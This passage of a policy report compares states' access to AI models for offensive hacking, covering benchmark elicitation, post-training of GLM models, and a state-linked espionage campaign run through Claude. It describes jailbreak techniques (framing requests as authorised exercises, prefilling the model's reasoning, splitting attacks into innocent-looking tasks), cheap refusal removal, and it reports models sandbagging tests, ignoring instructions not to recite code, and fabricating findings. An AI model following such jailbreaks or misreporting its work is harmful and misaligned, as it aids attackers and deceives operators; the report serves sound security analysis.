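The wording of a task greatly affects whether a model refuses it. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which present exploit development as a technical exercise. CAISI also left the American models' trained-in refusals in place, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the gap between them and GLM-5.2.

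A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse. A capture-the-flag challenge is easy to recognise as an exercise, but the idea that models try less hard as a result is conjecture for the cyber tests behind the national comparisons. Neither CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 nor UK AISI's analysis of open-weight models describes a check for deliberate underperformance. Z.ai advertises its hacking scores, so it would have little to gain from training a model to look weak. It is at least as plausible that a test score overstates what an attacker could get from the unmodified model, because a model that cooperates in an obvious exercise may refuse to attack what looks like a real company.

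### A sensitivity check on one published gap

On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. To close that gap, better elicitation would have to raise GLM-5.2's score by 31.2 percentage points.

The largest recent gain measured on hacking tasks with a fixed model comes from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose model went from 7 of 33 challenges in the worst scaffold to 19 in the best combination. Adding those 36 percentage points to both models would push GPT-5.5 above 100%, so it is better to work with odds. The gain took the odds of success from 7/26 to 19/14, a factor k of about 5. A model with success rate p then reaches

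kp / (1 − p + kp).

| Assumption | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 39% | 71% |
| Gain for GLM-5.2 only | 77% | 71% |
| Gain for both models | 77% | 92% |

The ranking stays the same if both models benefit equally. If only GLM-5.2 benefits, it matches the other model when its odds improve by a factor of about 3.7 and ranks higher with any larger improvement.

Multiplying only GLM-5.2's odds of success by 5 is too generous, because that factor is measured from CAI, which barely attempted the challenges. CAISI's scaffold is more like GCAI, a small loop with five tools. GCAI solved 10 challenges, and going from 10 to 19 multiplies the odds by 3.1. That would raise GLM-5.2 to about 67%, which is slightly below GPT-5.5 and within the margin of error. Codex and Claude Code each solved 15, and going from 15 to 19 multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which would raise GLM-5.2 to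 51%. These estimates assume that a gain measured with alias2-mini on Cybench carries over to another model and another test, which nobody has checked.

Repairing the Japanese scaffold raised GLM-5.3's odds of success on ExploitBench about 27-fold, enough to change almost any ranking. But the test had been broken before the repair, and CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show no sign of a similar fault.

GPT-5.5 is therefore very probably the better model on these challenges. The ranking of two states that use these models is less certain, because an agency skilled at elicitation could plausibly get about as much from GLM-5.2 as a less skilled agency would get from GPT-5.5 in a plain scaffold.

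## Further training after a model is built

Better prompts, better scaffolds and larger budgets can improve a model's performance without changing its parameters. Post-training changes the parameters, so scores measured beforehand no longer apply. A state can post-train an open-weight model itself, or have a domestic developer post-train a base model that the public may never see.

Versions of a model that differ in this way can share a name, as the two versions of Mythos Preview do. Z.ai's table of benchmark results has a column for "DeepSeek-V4 Pro-0813", presumably a version dated 13 August, while the eight-month lag CAISI reported is for the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

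Developers now do much of this training with reinforcement learning. They put the model in a simulated workspace, called an environment, and give it a task. A grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to repeat what worked. Hacking suits this method because software can check many of the results, such as whether a program crashed or the model found a piece of hidden text.

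### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model card *GLM-5.3* states that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". If so, the difference between them shows what further training can add in about two months. Z.ai has published the weights of both, so anyone with enough storage could compare them for signs that the base had changed.

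The table compares the two models on hacking and on ordinary programming. The last column shows how many times higher GLM-5.3's odds of success are.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, flaws with code execution (Japan) | 0 of 41 | 7 of 41 | not defined |
| Binary Exploitation (Anthropic) | 0 of 100 | 4 of 100 | not defined |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task (Z.ai) | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | about 3.7 |
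| CyberGym (Z.ai) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1, command-line work (Z.ai) | 81.0% | 88.2% | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering (Z.ai) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0, harder command-line work (Z.ai) | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 |

On the first two tests, the number of complete exploits rose from zero. Anthropic's result of four to none is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. They would produce one as uneven as the Japanese result about one time in 85. GLM-5.2's 39 solved tasks on ExploitGym show that it could already build some exploits, so the extra training strengthened an existing ability.

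CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to an American model from February, and GLM-5.3 roughly matched one from April. With two months of post-training on an old base model, Z.ai therefore made about as much progress as American developers had made between February and April, including the large jump in April. By August, GLM-5.2's June score was a badly outdated measure of what China could do with that base model.

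The training did not improve everything. GLM-5.3 did no better than GLM-5.2 in Semgrep's search for missing access checks. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory in a test by Irregular that explicitly forbade this, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Irregular warned that training can reinforce this behaviour if it rewards correct answers without checking how the model got them. An intelligence agency that trained a model only on whether it reached the target might end up with one that succeeds more often but ignores orders about which machines to leave alone.

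### Whether Z.ai aimed at hacking

News reports disagree about whether Z.ai intended to make GLM-5.3 better at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. KrASIA reported that Z.ai had not trained it as a dedicated cybersecurity model, and that the new abilities appeared as the company expanded its training on software engineering. Z.ai calls the abilities "emergent" and says they developed faster than it expected.

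These accounts are compatible if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and its ability to build exploits improved largely as a by-product. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives this explanation, reporting that Z.ai deliberately added data and environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws, but did not intend the ExploitBench score to more than double. The article also attributes the improvement to rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities, so some training tasks may have involved exploits. Z.ai has not disclosed the data it used.

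The benchmark results fit the by-product explanation fairly well. GLM-5.3's odds on ExploitGym rose by a factor of about 3.7, within the range for ordinary programming (1.8 to 8.2). A general improvement in long technical tasks could have produced both gains. But odds on different tests are only loosely comparable, and targeted training could have produced the same numbers.

Much of the training consisted of long engineering jobs. In one, the model had to find out why another model's training was slow, fix the problem and prove that the fix did no damage. Z.ai needed more training environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some. A grader's verdict counted only if the grader accepted a known correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

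If the ability to build exploits comes partly from training models to program, a state whose companies compete to make good programming models will gain some offensive capability without seeking it. A state that deliberately trained models to build exploits could presumably gain more than Z.ai did.

### OpenAI's attempt to train a hacker

Deliberate training has also produced disappointing results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it. The researchers imagined an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

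The team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line, hacking tools and web access. They blocked sites with published solutions and held back a set of professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges for the final test. The trained model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. On the ranges, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's older closed model o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss.

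Other methods added no more than four percentage points. The team also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this might be feasible in a private test environment but hardly on a live network.

Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for general work of this kind, so training it on a few hundred more puzzles did not help much.

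This may explain why Z.ai succeeded where OpenAI did not. Z.ai trained on long and varied engineering tasks, which teach a model to manage its time and recover from mistakes. It also started from a much stronger model that evidently still had room to improve. OpenAI's result is therefore decent evidence that practice on puzzles adds little to a model that is weak at long tasks, but poor evidence about today's models. The researchers also say that their training set was small and contained no real examples of previously unknown flaws, though a state might have some.

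OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because a large gain would have made the release harder to justify. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the trained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of cyber risk. But OpenAI also published several reasons why it might have underestimated the model, including its use of a simple scaffold.

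### What further training costs

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), a study led by researchers at Princeton University, found a larger gain with very little compute. Using eight GPU-hours (eight hours on one high-end chip), the researchers improved an agent's success rate on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% in relative terms; a 40% gain would take a model from 50% to 70%. They considered several ways of using the compute, including repeated attempts, better prompts, and training the model on its own successful runs. The 40% therefore measures what an attacker can gain by any of these methods, not just by further training. InterCode-CTF is also an easy benchmark by current standards.

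Removing refusals from an open-weight model is also cheap, so refusals are no obstacle to a state that has the weights. Anthropic spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400, removing them from GLM-5.3, and the model lost only a few percent of its ability on some cyber tests, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*.

Training a large model to do better on difficult tasks takes much more hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Adjusting all of them by the usual methods takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 12 terabytes, which is about what 150 chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold. At Anthropic's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, a million dollars would pay for 150 chips for more than four months. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less memory, while long training attempts need extra chips to run the model. Many states could afford this.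 Staff who know how to build good environments and graders are probably harder to find, and the published weights don't come with environments or graders.

### Distillation and its part in Chinese scores

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is a cheaper way to improve a model if a stronger one is available. Companies often do this with their own models, but American providers forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones.

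In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It did not name Z.ai. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. Beijing rejects such charges, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they cannot see the American companies' full records or the Chinese companies' training data. Even if the accusations are true, the number of exchanges does not show how much of a model's ability came from them.

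The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a developer who trained a model on Claude's answers would have plenty of programming examples but very few exploits.

This is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. According to Kumari, neither Kimi K3 nor Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 solved any of the tasks on Anthropic's Binary Exploitation test. The two models also got about equally far on The Last Ones. Kimi K3's failure to build complete exploits was therefore normal for a model at its level of hacking ability. An explanation is still needed for why its hacking ability was so far below its general ability.

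The Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on Artificial Analysis' general index, but GLM-5.3 did far better at building exploits on ExploitBench. This may be because GLM-5.3's developer gave it more practice at finding flaws, while Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, had other priorities.

The OpenAI experiment also suggests that access to Claude's blocked answers would not necessarily have made Kimi K3 good at exploits. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by a stronger OpenAI model. This was distillation of hacking skill with no filter blocking the answers, and it did not improve the results. Their data came from fairly easy challenges, however, so a larger and harder set might have worked better.

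Distillation affects a country's future scores more than its present capability. If American companies cut off all access, the models that Chinese companies have already built would work as well as before. New models might improve more slowly, which would flatten China's line on CAISI's chart. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much Chinese progress relies on copied answers, which nobody outside the companies knows. Chinese developers could still learn from each other's open-weight models, and GLM-5.3 got better at building exploits even though American filters block most answers of that kind.

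Z.ai uses American products. It ran many of its tests in Claude Code and used an OpenAI model to judge the answers on one benchmark. Neither use is distillation, and Z.ai could replace both products, though losing them would be somewhat inconvenient.

### Versions that outsiders cannot test

Developers already withhold some versions of their models from the public. OpenAI did not release the attack-trained version of gpt-oss. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would at first limit the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. Hugging Face, which hosts GLM-5.3's weights, recorded 410,074 downloads in one month but lists only three further-trained versions, and an agency that had trained its own would have strong reason not to list it.

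An agency could also train a model on material that no company has, such as records of its past operations and exploits for flaws that only it knows about. It could build a copy of a target's network, with the same security software, and reward the model for reaching the data without setting off an alarm. Public cyber ranges seldom test stealth, so a model trained this way might improve greatly at real operations while its benchmark scores barely changed.

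Such material may be less useful than it sounds. Even a large agency probably has few exploits compared with the number of tasks developers use in training, and OpenAI gained little from 264 puzzles. Records of human operations may show which commands an officer typed but not why, and some will describe networks that have since changed. Training on secret material could also leak it. If GLM-5.3 can recite open-source code word for word, a model trained on secret exploits might recite those too, and anyone who stole its weights might be able to recover them.

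Nobody outside a government can measure the net effect of these advantages and drawbacks. Testers could narrow the uncertainty by repeating OpenAI's exercise on each leading open-weight model, with harder environments and a realistic budget. This would give a minimum estimate of what a capable state could do with the same weights. It would not cover a state that also had its own secret data or a domestic developer's unreleased base model.

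## Which models each state can use

A state needs a model's weights to post-train it, and at least an account with the provider to use it in operations. Few governments can get either for the American models that are best at hacking. American developers keep the weights private and offer the versions with the fewest safeguards only to organisations they have vetted. The best Chinese models score lower, but almost any government can download them.

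### Restricted release

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The company did not plan to make the model generally available, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms were participating in early June, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that more financial firms were gaining access at the time.

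On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A government that pays for Anthropic's best model through an ordinary Fable 5 subscription therefore gets an older model for most hacking work.

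OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its most capable models for exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and limits the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's Zero Energy results for that model come from a version with its cyber safeguards disabled, so they don't show what an ordinary customer could do with it.

Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 much more briefly, holding back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Axios described a tiered programme that gave selected partners access in controlled environments. Subscribers and API customers could already use the model for ordinary work. After Z.ai released the weights, it could no longer control who used the model's cyber abilities.

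The refusals trained into GLM-5.3 are a weak barrier even to someone who doesn't modify its weights. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests the model refused a plainly malicious request, but engaged with it 64% of the time when the researchers presented it as an authorised security exercise. When they also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning, the figure rose to 92%. A version with its refusals removed engaged every time. Fasano and colleagues say that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The main difference, that nobody can remove the refusals from a model whose weights they don't have, doesn't depend on Anthropic's figures, which come from testing a competitor's product against its own.

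### Scores for versions that most states cannot get

CAISI tested American models in two configurations for its July report on GLM-5.2. To measure capability, it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off. In a separate test of safeguards, it ran the public versions of American models on ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages each could complete before being blocked, up to 300. The report gives no ExploitBench score for the public versions, so a government considering a subscription cannot learn from it how well the product would build exploits.

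CAISI ran the Chinese models without any added safeguards in both parts of the report, because someone who hosts them would have none. Its capability table compares these models, which anyone can download, with American models without their safeguards, a form that few foreign governments can obtain. This is a reasonable way to compare how good each country's developers are at building models. But only users who can get the American models without safeguards have the advantage shown in the table, and most American companies and nearly all foreign states cannot.

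The same problem affects results from simulated networks. UK AISI and CAISI wrote in their assessment of Kimi K3 that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. If a customer gave one of those models the same task, a filter might stop the model early.

The ranking for ordinary customers could even be the reverse of the published one. If Fable 5's classifiers blocked every request to build an exploit, Opus 4.8 would handle those requests instead. In Z.ai's table of results, Opus 4.8 captured 40.0% of the ExploitBench flags and GLM-5.3 captured 54.4%. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could then build better exploits than a paying Fable 5 customer, even though the model behind Fable 5 is much stronger than GLM-5.3. However, the table lists "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" at 78.0%, nearly twice Opus 4.8's score, so Opus 4.8 cannot have handled most of those tasks. Baptista and Chen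 attribute the 78.0% to Mythos 5, which makes more sense.

A skilled intelligence service might get around the classifiers, possibly with a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic says that nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, but it expects that someone eventually will. A state that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

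A foreign agency that used Fable 5 to plan an intrusion would still risk revealing its target and methods to Washington. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. In June the company also promised to notify the US government of significant patterns of misuse. Some state hackers have used American services anyway, but an agency that runs open weights on its own computers avoids this risk. NDTV made the same point about criminals, who can run GLM-5.2 unobserved.

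### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

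The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This order instead covered every foreigner in the world, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

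Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the order kept very little from foreign attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and outsiders cannot compare it with the government's reasoning.

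Access returned in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, which DW identifies as American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls altogether. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

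Washington kept some influence after it dropped the licence requirement. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The next day it announced that access was restored, but did not say whether this included every foreign partner. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests.

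The administration also influenced OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 that month, apparently without an export order. Wingrove and Metz report that it asked OpenAI to limit the first version to government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. A foreign government that plans to rely on an American model therefore has to consider what Washington might ask the developer to do, as well as what American law forbids.

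Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone. GLM-5.2 was much weaker, but no government could have switched off the copies people downloaded that week.

### Chinese customers and American allies

Anthropic does not sell its models in China. Since September 2025 it has also refused customers anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies based in China or in other countries it does not serve. Anthropic has complained about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that the rule is hard to enforce for models on general sale. But a Chinese agency that signed up under a false name would get only the public version, with the classifiers running. To use Mythos 5, it would have to pass Anthropic's vetting or work through a partner that had already passed.

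Britain has the best-documented access of any American ally. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and was among the organisations that attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. In July, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were turned off. All of this access was for testing, and no public document appears to say whether GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, may use the same models for its own operations.

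Test access is valuable even if it comes with a ban on operational use. British officials can learn months before most other governments what an attacker could do with such a model, and can warn the organisations they protect. They also learn which prompts, scaffolds and budgets work well. Some of that knowledge would carry over to open-weight models, which Britain can use as it likes.

Britain's access also depends on American consent. As Anthropic described it, the June order made no exception for allies, so it would have covered British testers. It is unclear whether UK AISI lost access for those 18 days.

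Little is known about other allies' access. In its two statements about the order, Anthropic doesn't name any foreign government that had Mythos-class models or give terms of access for one. Foreign companies that joined Glasswing may have helped their own governments indirectly by repairing software those governments use, which would improve a country's defences but not its ability to attack. A claim that "the allies" have Mythos should therefore specify which ally, which version and what that ally is allowed to do with it.

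### Governments and their own companies

The US government has more access to American models than anyone outside the companies that make them. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside government evaluators and computing power for government testing and research. These commitments add to the arrangements under which CAISI has been testing unreleased models. They concern evaluation and security research, and none gives an agency the right to use a model for attacks.

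An American model's high score doesn't mean that the American armed forces can use it. Anthropic wanted additional restrictions on military use of its models, and its contract talks with the Defense Department broke down. Early in 2026 the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and began looking for other AI providers.

The dispute probably does little to weaken the United States in this comparison. In Z.ai's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol captured 76.5% of the ExploitBench flags, only 1.5 percentage points less than Anthropic's model. If OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, the armed forces could lose Anthropic and still have a model about as good at building exploits. A country with only one leading developer would be in a weaker position. The label has also not kept all of the Defense Department away from restricted models. The National Security Agency, which is part of the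 department, used one to search for flaws in Microsoft products.

There is much less evidence about China. A Chinese agency can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 without an agreement with the developer, so there is no contract for outsiders to find. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, modify and resell it for any purpose. Chinese officers can therefore use that model on freer terms than the Pentagon could get from Anthropic for Claude. American officers can use it on the same terms, though they might worry about hidden flaws in a Chinese model.

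It is less clear whether Chinese agencies get models that the public does not. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese developer would find it harder to refuse a government request than Anthropic did. But the law is not evidence that any agency has asked for or received an unreleased model. It is also unclear whether a government body was among the partners that evaluated GLM-5.3 before Z.ai released the weights.

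Chinese agencies may also receive a model's output without using the model themselves. The company 360 says Chinese authorities confirmed 105 of the flaws that its Tulongfeng tool found. If so, the authorities had details of those flaws no matter who ran the tool, and those details might be enough for an agency interested in a particular program.

### Four positions

A state's score should be the score of the best model it can use, whoever made it. Written as a formula, this is

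state's score = max(domestic models, open-weight models, foreign closed models it has access to).

CAISI's national trend lines include only each country's own models. But any state with enough computing power can use any open-weight model, so its score must be at least as high as that of the best open-weight model.

The table applies the formula to four positions. For each position, it uses the highest published ExploitBench score described so far for a model in that position. The 78.0% for Mythos 5 comes from Z.ai's table, and the 61% for GLM-5.3 is CAISI's figure as reported by 日本時事新聞.

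| Position | Models available | Best public score | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: closed frontier developers | Own closed models, all open-weight models | 78.0% | Which agencies may use which versions for operations; unreleased models |
| China: open-weight developers | Own models, all open-weight models | about 61% | Unreleased models; chips for large-scale use |
| Britain: ally with test access | All open-weight models; closed American models for testing | about 61% for operations, 78.0% if test access extends to them | Terms of access; whether it would survive another order |
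| A state with neither | All open-weight models; public versions of some closed models | about 61% | Chips and skilled staff |

China ties with the state that has neither, because both can run GLM-5.3. If states were judged only by their domestic models, China would score 61% and the other state would have no score. Japan has no line on CAISI's chart, but Japan's AI Safety Institute has built working exploits with GLM-5.3.

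The size of the American lead in the table is uncertain. With the lower GLM-5.3 scores from Z.ai and the Japanese institute, the lead would be 24 to 26 points instead of 17. The American entry is also probably too low, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which solved a cyber range that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on an Epoch AI index, while CAISI estimated a gap of about four months. Either is a reasonable estimate of how far a state that relies on open-weight models is behind one that can use the best American models without safeguards.

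The open-weight score rose quickly over the summer. By Z.ai's figures, a state with no AI developers could more than double its score between June and about the end of August by replacing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, without any change to its hackers, budget or companies.

That gain depended on Z.ai's decision to publish the weights. If Z.ai kept the weights of its next model private and offered the full version only to Chinese customers, China would move ahead of Britain and of the state with neither, at least in operations for which those states cannot use American models. CAISI's chart would look the same whether or not Z.ai published the weights.

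American release decisions matter in the same way. The United States leads in the table because its developers withhold the weights and the unguarded versions of their best models. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, all four positions would score at least 76.5% that day, and American developers would be no less capable. For a comparison of states, the score matters less than the difference between what a country can use and what it lets others use.

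### Unreleased models and computing power

China and the state with no developers can use the same public models, but China could get ahead by using its developers' models before release. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of its launch, and Z.ai waited about two weeks to publish GLM-5.3's. These periods are short, but early access could begin before the launch, since a developer has a working model before it announces one. Z.ai's further training of GLM-5.2 raised its ExploitBench score by 30 points in about two months. An agency with access to intermediate versions could have been well ahead of the public for much of that time.

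The same argument applies to the United States, which has documented access to unreleased models. It probably applies less to Britain, which has tested some models before release but whose operational rights are unknown. Public scores can't show how large these advantages are, because the unreleased models have none. A government could estimate its own advantage by running ExploitBench on each unreleased model it can use and comparing the result with the best open-weight score to date.

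Computing power could break the tie in either direction. Stored at 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 753 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, one of the types CAISI rented to test GLM-5.2, has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold GLM-5.3 and run it. At the $2 per chip-hour that Anthropic paid when it removed the model's refusals, renting the server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. Kimi K3 is much larger and would need about 20 such chips at the same precision.

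One server might be enough to attack a single target. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in about 12% of Anthropic's attempts on ExploitBench. At that rate, 18 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. If each attempt takes two hours and a server can run 20 at once, a state with one server would finish all 18 in two hours. Having 1,000 servers would hardly make it faster.

A large campaign that makes 18 attempts on each of 10,000 flaws needs 180,000 attempts. One server making 240 attempts a day would take 750 days, by which time most of the flaws would probably have been repaired. A thousand servers would take 18 hours. These running times are invented, and some flaws could not be exploited in any number of attempts, but the ratio between the two states' running times depends only on how many servers each has. Two states with the same model and the same ExploitBench score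 could therefore differ a thousandfold in how many targets they can attack in a week.

Running 1,000 servers for a year would cost about $140 million at the same price. China can certainly afford that, but it would be a serious expense for most small states. China's access to chips is less certain than its budget, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. A rich country on good terms with Washington might find it easier to buy or rent them, and could then get more out of GLM-5.3 than some Chinese agencies can. An intelligence agency would probably want its own servers for secret work, because the owner of rented servers can cut off a customer just as a model's provider can.

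## What state hacking operations show

Several states already use AI models to break into real networks. Most of the public evidence comes from AI developers, which can see what customers ask their models to do, and from security firms that investigate break-ins for the victims (Google does both).

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to attack other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into about one target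 in seven.

The operators built software that broke each attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to several instances of Claude through Claude Code. The operators also posed as employees of security firms testing a network's defences. Claude then explored the networks, found and exploited flaws, tried the passwords it collected and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Humans chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take.

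Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing security. Claude wrote some attack code, but Anthropic describes nothing like the browser exploits in ExploitBench, where American models have a large lead. A gap on that test might have made little difference to this campaign.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. The company based these estimates on the pace and volume of requests, which reached several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The operator's share of the working time was therefore about 1–14%.

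If people do a share h of the work in each operation, the same staff can run up to 1/h times as many operations, which is five to ten times as many when h is between 10% and 20%. This is an upper limit because it assumes that staff time is the only constraint and that people would otherwise have done all of Claude's work themselves.

Claude's errors reduced this gain. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. On a capture-the-flag test, software rejects a wrong answer almost instantly, so a model that makes many false claims can score as well as one that makes few. In a real operation, the more accurate model would save its operators time.

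Outside experts had questions about Anthropic's account. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray did not settle the details of the campaign, but he argued that even people who think AI hacking is still poor would be foolish to assume it will stay that way.

The published evidence is thin. Anthropic names no victims, provides no technical traces for other defenders to look for, and does not explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state. It also does not define "tactical work" or identify the version of Claude. The company had an interest in making its model look powerful and its monitoring look effective, and it recommends Claude for defence in the same report. But it also admitted, against that interest, that Claude had carried out much of a spying campaign and invented some of the results. It is reasonable to believe that the campaign happened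 much as Anthropic describes, and to treat the 80–90% figure as one company's rough estimate.

### What the choice of Claude implies

GTG-1002 supports two opposite conclusions about national scores. The first is that the scores didn't reflect what the group could do, because it used an American model, Claude. A trend line for Chinese models would have looked the same whether or not Chinese hackers could use Claude.

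The other conclusion is that the campaign confirms the scores. The group could have downloaded a Chinese model and run it unobserved. Instead it used a service that excludes Chinese customers and could have detected and banned the group. It is unlikely to have taken that risk if it had thought a Chinese model was just as good. DeepSeek's models also performed worse than American ones in CAISI's comparison that same month.

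The scores may have correctly shown which country built the better models and still have understated what a Chinese agency could do.

The group's choice of Claude is also fairly weak evidence about Chinese models. The group may have wanted Claude Code's ready-made scaffold, or it may have been trying several models. The national-security publication Lawfare mentions an article from that November, probably about this campaign, which suggested that the hackers were testing how useful AI could be to China's Ministry of State Security. If they also tested other companies' models, Anthropic would not have seen those tests.

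Relying on a foreign service left the group open to being cut off, and Anthropic spent ten days tracing and banning its accounts. But a ban does not undo intrusions already made with a model, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, which may not have needed Claude.

### State groups in 2026

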